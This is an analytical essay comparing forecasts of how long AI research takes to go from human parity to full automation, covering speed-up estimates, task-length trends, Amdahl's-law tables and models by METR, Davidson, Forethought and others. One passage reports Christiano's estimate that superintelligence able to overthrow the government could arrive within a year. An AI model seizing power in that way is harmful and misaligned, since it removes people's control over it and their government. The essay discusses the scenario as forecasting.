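To estimate the speed-up, they started by assuming that coding becomes about 100 times as fast. Experiments would still take time to run, and people would still have to think about the results. A company could respond by concentrating its chips on the most valuable project, which they guessed would speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Smaller experiments and less wasted compute might each add a factor of 1.2 to 2, and more elaborate experiments a factor of 1.1 to 1.5. Identical coders would also share blind spots, which might slow research by up to 20%. From these guesses they calculated a software speed-up of 5.8, which they lowered to 5.

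One estimate of the speed-up at the second milestone is 25-fold, based mostly on small surveys. In these surveys, researchers estimated how much their work would slow down with a tenth of the compute, and how much faster a company would progress if all its staff were as good as its best.

If the speed-up rises from 5 to 25, the formula shortens a four-year gap to 0.4 years. The 15% chance of no gap lowers the median slightly. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gave a median of 0.3 years, with a one in ten chance of more than 0.95 years. An aggregate of four forecasts from the forecasting firm FutureSearch was longer, at 0.55 years, with an upper figure of 2.1 years.

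This forecast approximately measures the time from parity to full automation, but its milestones don't match exactly. With a speed-up of 5, people working alone would progress at a fifth of the pace they reach with the AI. The company is therefore past parity if its superhuman coders could progress faster than that without people. If they can't, because they choose experiments badly, parity comes later. The endpoint requires more than full automation, since a superhuman AI researcher must also be far faster and more numerous than the people it replaces.

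Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the forecast relies substantially on intuition. For example, they didn't calculate how much harder ideas would become to find, but tried to allow for it in their guesses about years. Their two speed-ups also come from different methods. When they extended the breakdown that produced the speed-up of 5 to the superhuman AI researcher, they got 417, which they rejected as too high. Using 417 would reduce the time needed to cross a four-year gap only from 0.4 years to 0.18. An error in the starting speed-up would matter more. The company would need a year to cross the same gap if its speed-up started at 2, close to the estimates for Anthropic in late 2026, and ended at 10.

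### Coding first, research judgement second

The AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in December 2025, replaced the single guess at how many years the transition takes with a simulation of two skills, coding and research taste. The simulation's first stage ends with the Automated Coder, the point of parity for coding. The second ends when AI matches the research taste of the best human researchers. The company developing it then no longer needs people for software research.

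The length of the second stage depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's research taste already is when coding is automated, and how fast that taste improves. In the model, the best human researchers get about 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. An AI's taste improves with effective compute, and the AI replaces each group of researchers as it surpasses them, though replacing the weakest helps only a little. Research speeds up much more once everyone relies on an AI whose taste keeps improving, so progress would be slow at first if the AI's taste were mediocre when coding is automated.

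Kokotajlo's median dates for the two milestones were about a year apart. Lifland's version of the model gave a 26% chance of reaching superintelligence within a year of the Automated Coder and 43% within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out automated chip design and production, and because companies could switch to research that needs less compute. Superintelligence comes well after full automation of research, so full automation must be at least as likely within the same periods.

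Separating the two skills allows each to be tested on its own, but in late 2025 there was hardly any data on how quickly AI's research taste was improving. Lifland and colleagues estimated the rate from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures. Kokotajlo trusted the model less for the speed of this transition than for its starting date. The split may also be too sharp. METR treats the early stages of research taste as continuous with the planning that coding requires. If that is right, an AI that can plan and finish large coding projects would already have much of the judgement that research needs, and the second stage would be short.

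Most of the forecast changes in 2026 were to when the transition would start. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Their medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the expected wait between the two milestones changed little.

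A later revision did affect the estimated wait. It added the time a company needs to train a new model before it benefits from a new method, which made very fast transitions less likely. One forecaster also imposed a minimum of six months on a quarter of the simulated transitions from the Automated Coder to expert-level AI, in case real research has sequential steps that the model omits. In the other direction, Lifland raised the assumed rate of improvement by about 10% because of new tests of research taste.

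### Task length and lists of tasks

The first stage of the AI Futures Model originally relied on METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that an AI can complete with a given reliability. The AI Futures Project estimated in early 2026 that this horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

The same trend could, in principle, measure the gap from parity to full automation. Suppose AI reaches parity when it can complete one-month tasks and full automation when it can complete one-year tasks. Task length then has to grow 12-fold, or 3.6 doublings, which takes about 14 months at the faster rate. If full automation instead requires tasks that would take one person 100 years, such as a large team's project, the gap is 41 months. No one knows what task length corresponds to either milestone. In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo cut the length required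 for the Automated Coder from three years to one after seeing how capable Claude Opus 4.6 was, which by itself brings the milestone forward by about six months.

The trend might also steepen as tasks get longer. Someone who can plan a two-year project may need few new skills to plan a four-year one, so later doublings could be easier. METR found that changing the parameter for this effect could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049 in the AI Futures Model. By the later revision, the forecasters were giving more weight to another trend, the growth in how much AI speeds up programmers.

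Epoch AI objects that forecasters often extrapolate task length and effective compute because both are easy to measure. An AI that can fine-tune a small language model may still be unable to coordinate five projects across a million lines of code with no clear criterion for success. Forecasting from effective compute also requires guessing how much of it would match the best researchers.

Epoch AI's alternative is an inventory of research tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. The category for running systems, for example, covers monitoring training runs, maintaining large computing clusters, and keeping released models available to users. Epoch AI split a task in two whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. On Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale, a rating of 2 means that AI speeds up parts of a task while a person does most of the work. At 3, AI does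 large parts of the task under close direction, and at 4 it completes most of the task from a broad request while a person supervises and approves the results.

Duration can't be estimated from a single round of ratings. Repeating the ratings every few months could show how long a typical task takes to go from 3 to 5, and whether the tasks that need research taste are falling behind. But the ratings are subjective, and most of the uncertainty about full automation is about the difference between 4 and 5. A company might keep approving an AI's work long after the approval had stopped making any difference.

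METR's model treats the share of automated tasks as a single number that rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve. Raising the share from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. In the median simulation, the share passes 99% in 2032, six to seven years after starting at 25 to 50%. Like Davidson's interval, this one begins before parity. The model also assumes that AI will not separately improve research taste, although such improvement could make the transition faster.

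### Direct judgements

Some researchers estimate the time from parity to full automation without a model. In April 2026, Cotra guessed in Planned Obsolescence that AI research would reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later, and supremacy "within another year". Full automation normally comes between parity and supremacy, so Cotra's guess implies that it would come less than a year after parity. Cotra expects progress to accelerate massively at parity because millions of AI researchers would in effect be working on AI, compared with thousands of people today.

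If software progress averaged three times the reference rate over that year, AI could cross a gap of only three years, compared with ten years at ten times the rate. Cotra's guess is therefore compatible with quite a wide gap if the large workforce speeds up research that much. It might not if the copies all choose experiments badly or a fixed supply of chips limits how many experiments they can run.

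Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much longer wait, with a median of 2040 for full automation (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). In the debate, Erdil gave a 10 to 20% chance that, over the next three years, better AIs would keep making much better use of the same compute and data, through many orders of magnitude of improvement. Erdil mainly argued that the evidence is too weak to support high confidence in such a loop. Kokotajlo, the other guest, put the chance above 50% and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027.

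Patel does not define full automation when summarizing Erdil's view. It may mean automating the whole economy, since Erdil has argued that broad automation will produce most of AI's value, in which case AI research alone could be automated earlier. Erdil also gave no date for parity. If parity came in 2030, roughly as Cotra's guesses imply, a median of 2040 for full automation would put ten years between the two. With a software speed-up of at least 2 throughout, that implies a gap of at least 20 years of unaided human progress. Anyone who accepts the 2026 estimates of the speed-up and still expects a ten-year transition must therefore believe either that the gap is several times wider than Kokotajlo and Lifland thought, or that the speed-up will shrink as compute runs short and ideas get harder to find.

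The view of Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, is closer to Kokotajlo's. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will arrive within a year, counting from November 2026 and not from parity. An AI that powerful could presumably do AI research without people, so his estimate implies a substantial chance that whatever remains of the gap between parity and full automation will take less than a year.

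| Forecast | Starts at | Ends at | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 20% of software and hardware research tasks | 100% of those tasks | 4.3 years in the model, 5 by own judgement |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman coder | Superhuman AI researcher | 0.3 years |
| AI Futures Model, with Kokotajlo's dates | Parity for coding | Taste of the best human researchers | About 1 year |
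| METR | 25 to 50% of research tasks | 99% of research tasks | 6 to 7 years |
| Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence | Parity | Supremacy | Up to 1 year |
| Erdil, in Patel | November 2026 | Full automation, undefined | About 13 years |

The three forecasts that begin nearest to parity all give a year or less. They are not independent, because Kokotajlo contributed to two of them, and all three depend on AI greatly speeding up research soon after the transition begins. Most of the longer forecasts measure a period that starts earlier or ends later, so they conflict with the short ones less than they appear to. In Davidson's and METR's models, the time from parity onward could be a small part of the total or most of it, depending on how hard the last tasks are.

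### The last tasks

On METR's curve, the last few per cent could take longest, because once AI does more than half the work, each multiplication of effective compute by a fixed factor automates roughly a constant fraction of what remains. If one such multiplication takes AI from 50% to 73% of the work, the next four take it to 88%, 95%, 98% and 99.3%. Getting from 90% to 99% requires multiplying effective compute by about as much as getting from 50% to 90%, and the share never reaches 100%.

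Under METR's assumptions about labour and compute, using automation to cut the human share of the work to a tenth makes research only 1.2 to 2.2 times as fast. Meanwhile, further software improvements become harder to find.

There is a historical precedent for a long tail of tasks that are hard to automate. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* suggests that machines may have automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, when most people worked in agriculture, but that the methods used bring us nowhere near automating the rest. AI could likewise take over much of AI research by using its memory, speed and reliability, along with plentiful data and results that a computer can check. The remaining tasks would be those where these advantages help least, probably including setting goals and planning very large training runs.

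The shape of the tail depends on an untested assumption about where the curve levels off. METR's curve approaches 100% without reaching it, whereas the AI Futures Model's curve for coding levels off at 105%, so that AI eventually does everything. At a steepness in the middle of METR's range, getting from 90% to 99% on the first curve takes about 900 times as much effective compute, while getting from 90% to 100% on the second takes about 30 times as much. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the first takes about three years and still leaves some work for people, and the second takes about a year and a half. METR calls the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary and describes its own decision not to allow full automation as deliberately conservative.

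The 25% threshold for full automation makes the tail less of an obstacle. Suppose people do only the last 5% of the work, but AIs do everything else so fast that this 5% takes up nearly all the time. If AIs could do that work three quarters as fast as people and equally well, removing the people would slow research by only 25%. AIs also work around the clock and in many copies, so once they can do a task, they may soon do it faster than people. But if they cannot do an essential task at all, or do it much worse however long they take, research without people could still nearly stop.

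Companies also have more reason to automate a task when it holds up everything else. They can build training tasks for it, assign their best researchers to it and collect data from the people who still do it. Kokotajlo expects current limitations, such as AI's need for far more data than a person needs, to "melt away relatively quickly" once research accelerates. The forecast for AI 2027 includes a 15% chance that AI gains the last skills at the same time as the others. One reason is that people have often been wrong about which skills would be hard for machines. Another is that a great engineer may differ from a great scientist mainly in what they know.

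Davidson's post adds that partial automation is difficult because the tasks in a job depend on one another, and an organisation normally takes years to rearrange them so that a machine can do some of them. An AI able to do the whole job would not need this rearrangement, so partial automation may come only slightly before full automation. This argument is weaker for AI research than for most work. Davidson expects fewer delays there, and by 2026 people at AI companies had already reorganised much of their coding around agents.

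How quickly the last tasks are automated depends on which tasks they are. Choosing small experiments no longer seems likely to take many years to automate, since Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts' scores with less than half the compute in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests. Automating decisions about the largest training runs could take longer, because AIs get few attempts to learn from. Three-month runs allow about four attempts a year, and 20-day runs would allow only about 18, if faster progress made such short runs worthwhile.

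## How the pace of progress changes as automation spreads

The time to full automation depends on how much research speeds up as tasks are automated. The simplest case assumes that every research task is necessary and that AIs do the automated ones in almost no time. Researchers then spend all their time on the rest. If those remaining tasks used to take up a tenth of the working day, researchers now get ten times as much done. When AIs do a share f of the work, the labour speed-up is 1/(1 − f), which is known as Amdahl's law.

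The table also shows the software speed-up, with labour and compute weighted equally, and the overall speed-up if software previously accounted for half of AI progress.

| Share of work automated | Labour speed-up | Software speed-up | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 100 | 10 | 5.5 |

The first 90% of automation raises the software speed-up from 1 to 3.2, and the next 9% raises it to 10, so about three quarters of the gain comes from that 9%. A company could automate most of its research and see only a modest change in pace, then speed up a lot while automating a few remaining tasks. Whether the larger speed-up comes much later depends on how long those tasks take to automate.

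The late gains also require AIs to be extremely fast. If they do their tasks only ten times as fast as people, automating 99% of the work gives a labour speed-up of 9.2 instead of 100. The speed-up is the same if AIs finish instantly but checking each task takes people a tenth of the time they used to spend doing it.

### When tasks can substitute for each other

Research may not require tasks in fixed proportions. A team that can write code with almost no labour can build ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to build. The next table shows the labour speed-up for three elasticities of substitution between tasks, assuming that AIs do 1,000 times as much of each automated task as people used to.

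| Share of work automated | No substitution | Elasticity of 1/3 | Elasticity of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.8 | 45 |
| 90% | 10 | 32 | 630 |
| 99% | 100 | 710 | 980 |

The AI Futures Model uses the middle column's elasticity for coding tasks. With an elasticity of 1, the first half of automation achieves more than half of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Kwa assumed an elasticity of 1 in calculating a labour speed-up of 2.83 for Anthropic. If other work could not be substituted with coding, the speed-up could not have exceeded 2, because Kwa took coding to be half the job.

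Anthropic's experience suggests that extra code is a limited substitute for other research inputs. AI writes most of the company's code, yet its staff merge only about eight times as much as before, rather than hundreds of times as much. This is probably because extra code soon loses its value without more of the other inputs, although the need for people to review it could also explain the limited increase.

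### A model of gradual automation

METR's model of February 2026 builds on the no-substitution case. Its central equation is:

growth rate of software = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β

L is the number of human researchers, C is compute and S is the level of software. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and β again measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The automated share f rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve. The model has eight inputs.

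| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Share of research automated in January 2026 | 25 to 50% |
| Growth in effective compute that raises the share from 50% to 73% | 4.5- to 67-fold |
| Labour's part of the combined exponent, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Combined exponent, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human researchers | Double yearly until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
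| Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more and more slowly |

In the simulations, the median date for 99% automation is 2032, and research output grows 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. Software efficiency rises between a thousandfold and ten-millionfold in most runs. Over nine years, that averages about 2- to 6-fold a year, compared with 5-fold at the start. The growth in research output mostly offsets the increasing difficulty of the problems, so the pace of software progress hardly rises and often falls.

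The date of 99% automation depends most on β and the steepness of the automation curve. The median date is before 2036 unless going from 50% to 73% automation takes more than a 37-fold increase in effective compute. Labour's weight matters less, because automation and chip purchases both increase research output quickly. But in the fastest runs, there is much less compute per coder, human or AI, by 2030 than there is today, so those runs depend more on labour being able to replace experiments.

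METR describes its model's inputs as "basically educated guesses", taken from other forecasting models and from asking around. The model took about 15 hours to build and write up, and testing it on earlier data is probably impossible because AI automated so little research before 2025. METR argues that its main conclusions hold despite large simplifications, and that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. But models that share inputs will tend to agree even if those inputs are wrong.

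The later evidence from Anthropic fits this model poorly. If tasks can't substitute for one another, Cotra's labour speed-up of 10 implies that AI had automated 90% of the work by November 2026. Rising from 50% to 90% takes at least a 27-fold increase in effective compute on METR's curve, but at the model's starting rates effective compute would have grown only about 8- or 9-fold since January. With an elasticity of substitution of 1/3, the same speed-up requires only 78% automation, which the steepest version of the curve could just reach in that time. Otherwise, either Cotra's figure is too high, or automation was further along or spreading faster than METR assumed.

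### Growth spurts

The S-shaped curve is based on the assumption that automation spreads smoothly. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others, so that progress comes in spurts. They expect larger gains in work where checking results takes few resources, such as making models cheaper to run, than in work where it takes many, such as designing new architectures.

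When AI improves only one of two necessary processes, the other eventually limits overall efficiency, but progress may accelerate before it slows. Suppose the process that AI can improve initially accounts for 90% of the compute. Its efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, as in the accelerating example from Chan and colleagues. Overall efficiency grows at a rate of 4.9-fold a year during the first doubling and 7-fold during the third. By the sixth, about 15 months after the start, the rate has fallen to 3.3-fold a year, even though the process that AI can improve is improving faster than ever. Overall efficiency can never rise more than tenfold unless the other process improves too.

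A new spurt could begin if AI learned to improve the other process too. Each spurt would depend on AI mastering a different kind of work, and progress on one kind would not guarantee progress on the next, though a series of spurts might look like a smooth trend over a long period.

### Outrunning the tasks that people still do

Limits of this kind would also affect the economy as a whole. In Davidson and colleagues' general model, bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues that explains the work for a wider audience, begins with a version that has no bottlenecks. In that version, if AI automates every sector equally, growth becomes explosive once AI can do 13% of tasks, and automating 8% is enough to double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware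 research contributes about ten times as much towards explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, because returns have diminished less in hardware than elsewhere.

The 13% figure is based on an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, which means that adding AI workers always raises output, even if people still do the other 87% of tasks. Under Amdahl's law, the same automation would make labour at most 15% more productive, however many AI workers there were. Davidson and colleagues use the term "endogenous dampening" for the real-world version of this problem, in which adding more AI workers raises output less and less as they become plentiful. They consider such bottlenecks important, and note that an economy only just past the threshold might grow for many decades before the explosion became dramatic.

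Fast automation can offset the dampening because it shrinks the set of tasks that limit overall progress. METR's equation gives the required speed of automation for software research with compute fixed. If people do a tenth of the original work and AI takes over half of that, the people doing the rest become twice as productive. Progress accelerates only if this gain exceeds the growth in difficulty, so the work left to people must shrink by a factor of more than 2^(1/r) each time software doubles, where r is the returns to labour alone.

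For progress to accelerate by itself, with the r of 1.39 from Chan and colleagues, AI would have to take over more than 39% of the remaining work each time effective compute doubles. On METR's curve, a doubling removes only 15 to 37% once automation is well advanced. METR's other ranges allow an r of at most about 1.2, which would raise the requirement to 44%. Progress in METR's model therefore could not accelerate by itself and depends on continued growth in compute.

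### After full automation

Davidson and Houlden's simulation for Forethought starts when no tasks are left for humans. It assumes that nobody pauses the work for safety or legal reasons, and it holds compute constant. Each of its many runs randomly draws the initial jump in pace (2- to 32-fold), the starting r and the distance to the limits of software from Forethought's ranges.

Forethought reports the results in years of total AI progress at recent rates. Software supplied about half of that progress, so software alone would have to make six years' worth of advances at its recent rate to deliver three years of total progress. For comparison, about three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT.

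The last two columns of the table help separate the effect of the initial jump from that of feedback. They show the constant software speed-up that would produce each result and the chance that the initial jump alone is that large.

| Result | Probability in the simulation | Constant software speed-up required | Chance that the initial jump is that large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years of progress in 1 year | About 60% | 6 | 60% |
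| 3 years in 4 months | About 40% | 18 | 21% |
| 10 years in 1 year | About 20% | 20 | 17% |
| 10 years in 4 months | About 10% | 60 | 0% |

The most quoted result, a 60% chance of three years of progress in one year, is roughly what the assumed jump would give without feedback. Some runs start slowly but accelerate enough to reach three years of progress, while others start fast but slow down too much to reach it. Feedback matters more for the four-month results. No run starts with a speed-up of 60, so every run that makes ten years of progress in four months must accelerate.

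The size of the jump is therefore the most important input for the first result, and it rests on a few people's guesses. One source is a survey of five researchers. When asked directly how much faster AI progress would become, they gave answers from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. When they estimated the sources of the speed-up separately, the mean was 14, almost three times as high. Other estimates come from Kokotajlo and Lifland's interviews and judgements for AI 2027, so they add few independent opinions.

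Forethought largely accepts the criticism. It lists "garbage in, garbage out" among the model's limitations and says it does not put much faith in the specific numbers. It still defends the broader conclusion that progress, averaged over a year, could easily be more than 3 times as fast and might be more than 10 times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a major change of paradigm. That conclusion held in two variants of the model, one that uses some of the software gains to shorten training runs and one in which AI speeds up research gradually before full automation.

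The gradual variant looks more realistic after 2026. If AI already makes Anthropic's software progress two to three times as fast, part of the median eightfold jump has happened before full automation. Full automation would then multiply the pace by a further three or four or so, a much smaller change than the simulation's starting point suggests.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra argued in November 2026 that the acceleration at Anthropic could compound. Cotra thinks it is reasonable to assume by default that the speed-up will keep growing, and finds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

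A short calculation gives a similar date. It starts from a labour speed-up of 10, a software speed-up of 3 and an overall speed-up of 2. Over the previous year, the labour speed-up had grown by about 8% for each point on the capability index. If that growth continues, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress reaches ten times its old pace in about eight months, and the formula gives an infinite speed after about a year.

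This version leaves out the effect of ideas getting harder to find, which Cotra includes when estimating the current labour speed-up. If the effect is added, and returns to labour and compute together are 1, the forecast reverses. After a year, the labour speed-up has risen from 10 to about 65, but the software speed-up has fallen from 3 to 1.9 and the overall speed-up from 2 to 1.5, because problems get harder faster than researchers become more productive.

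In this calculation, the acceleration continues only if the returns exceed about 3.8. If the labour speed-up grew by 17% per point, the steepest of the estimates for mid-2026, returns above 1.8 would be enough. Cotra's conclusion therefore depends on a correct reading of the past year and on either returns well above the central estimate of Cunningham and colleagues or a faster rise in AI's usefulness to researchers.

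The starting point may also be too high. METR guessed that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Accounting for this lowers AI's share to less than 50%. If the pace rose 1.9-fold, AI alone would then have raised it less than 1.45-fold, and Cotra's method would give a labour speed-up of less than 3.6-fold instead of 10-fold. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but a company can increase experiment compute without making its largest training runs grow faster.

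Experiment compute could remain part of a feedback loop if revenue from better models paid for more chips. But a company can also get a one-time increase in experiment compute by moving chips from other uses, and the number of chips it can move is limited. Anyone who extrapolated from that increase as if it were a gain from AI would overestimate further acceleration.

Software gains might also shrink if compute stopped growing, since some algorithms help more in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) concludes that they would shrink, but probably only a little. Companies likely measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs do not grow enough in that time for old ideas to account for much of the measured gain. Comparisons over a decade, like the one between the LSTM and the Transformer,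 exaggerate the problem for anyone using companies' internal figures. Davidson is guessing about how companies measure progress, though, and asks them to publish the data.

The extrapolation would also fail if the recent fast progress were temporary. METR's evidence comes mainly from well-specified tasks, where AI should improve fastest. Even if the past year's trend is accurate, it could flatten once harder-to-check work, such as planning the largest training runs, becomes the main constraint.

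Mowshowitz accepts that a naive reading of the evidence supports the short timeline, but lists mistaken estimates and unexpected bottlenecks among the reasons it could be wrong. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, and all of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

### Three paths

The same returns to research can lead to a steady rise, a burst followed by a slowdown, or continued acceleration. The table compares three companies that have each automated 90% of their research. In all three, r is 1.39, λ is set to 1, and tasks cannot substitute for each other. The last two columns give the pace of software progress relative to its starting value.

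| Path | Human work left after each doubling of software | Compute | Pace after 5 doublings | Pace after 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | Falls by 29% | Growth adds 25% to the pace per doubling | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Burst, then slowdown | Halves five times, then stays the same | Fixed | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Continued acceleration | Keeps halving | Fixed | 2.6 | 7.0 |

In the first company, the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. Without more chips, progress would slow by 14% at each doubling, and it would speed up only if r were above 2. METR's simulations are closest to this path, although the pace is flat or falling in most of them.

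The second company cannot keep accelerating with the same staff and chips, whatever the value of r, because AI cannot learn some of its tasks and nothing can substitute for them. If the elasticity were 1, it would follow the third path, because AIs could make up for the scarce human work by doing more of everything else. Progress can also slow after a burst when AI does every task. This happens if r is below 1 after the initial jump or falls below 1 as software nears its limits, as it does in Forethought's median case.

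The third company needs both an r above 1 and a continuing supply of tasks that AI can take over. With an r of 0.7, its progress would slow by about a quarter at each doubling even though the remaining human work kept halving. Cotra's extrapolation assumes a path like this one.

The second and third paths are identical for the first five doublings, which take almost 16 months if the first takes 4.5 months. Software improves 32-fold in that time, and an observer cannot tell from the pace of progress which path a company is on. The observer might be able to tell from a list of the tasks that the company's people still do, if the same few tasks stayed on the list while everything else sped up.
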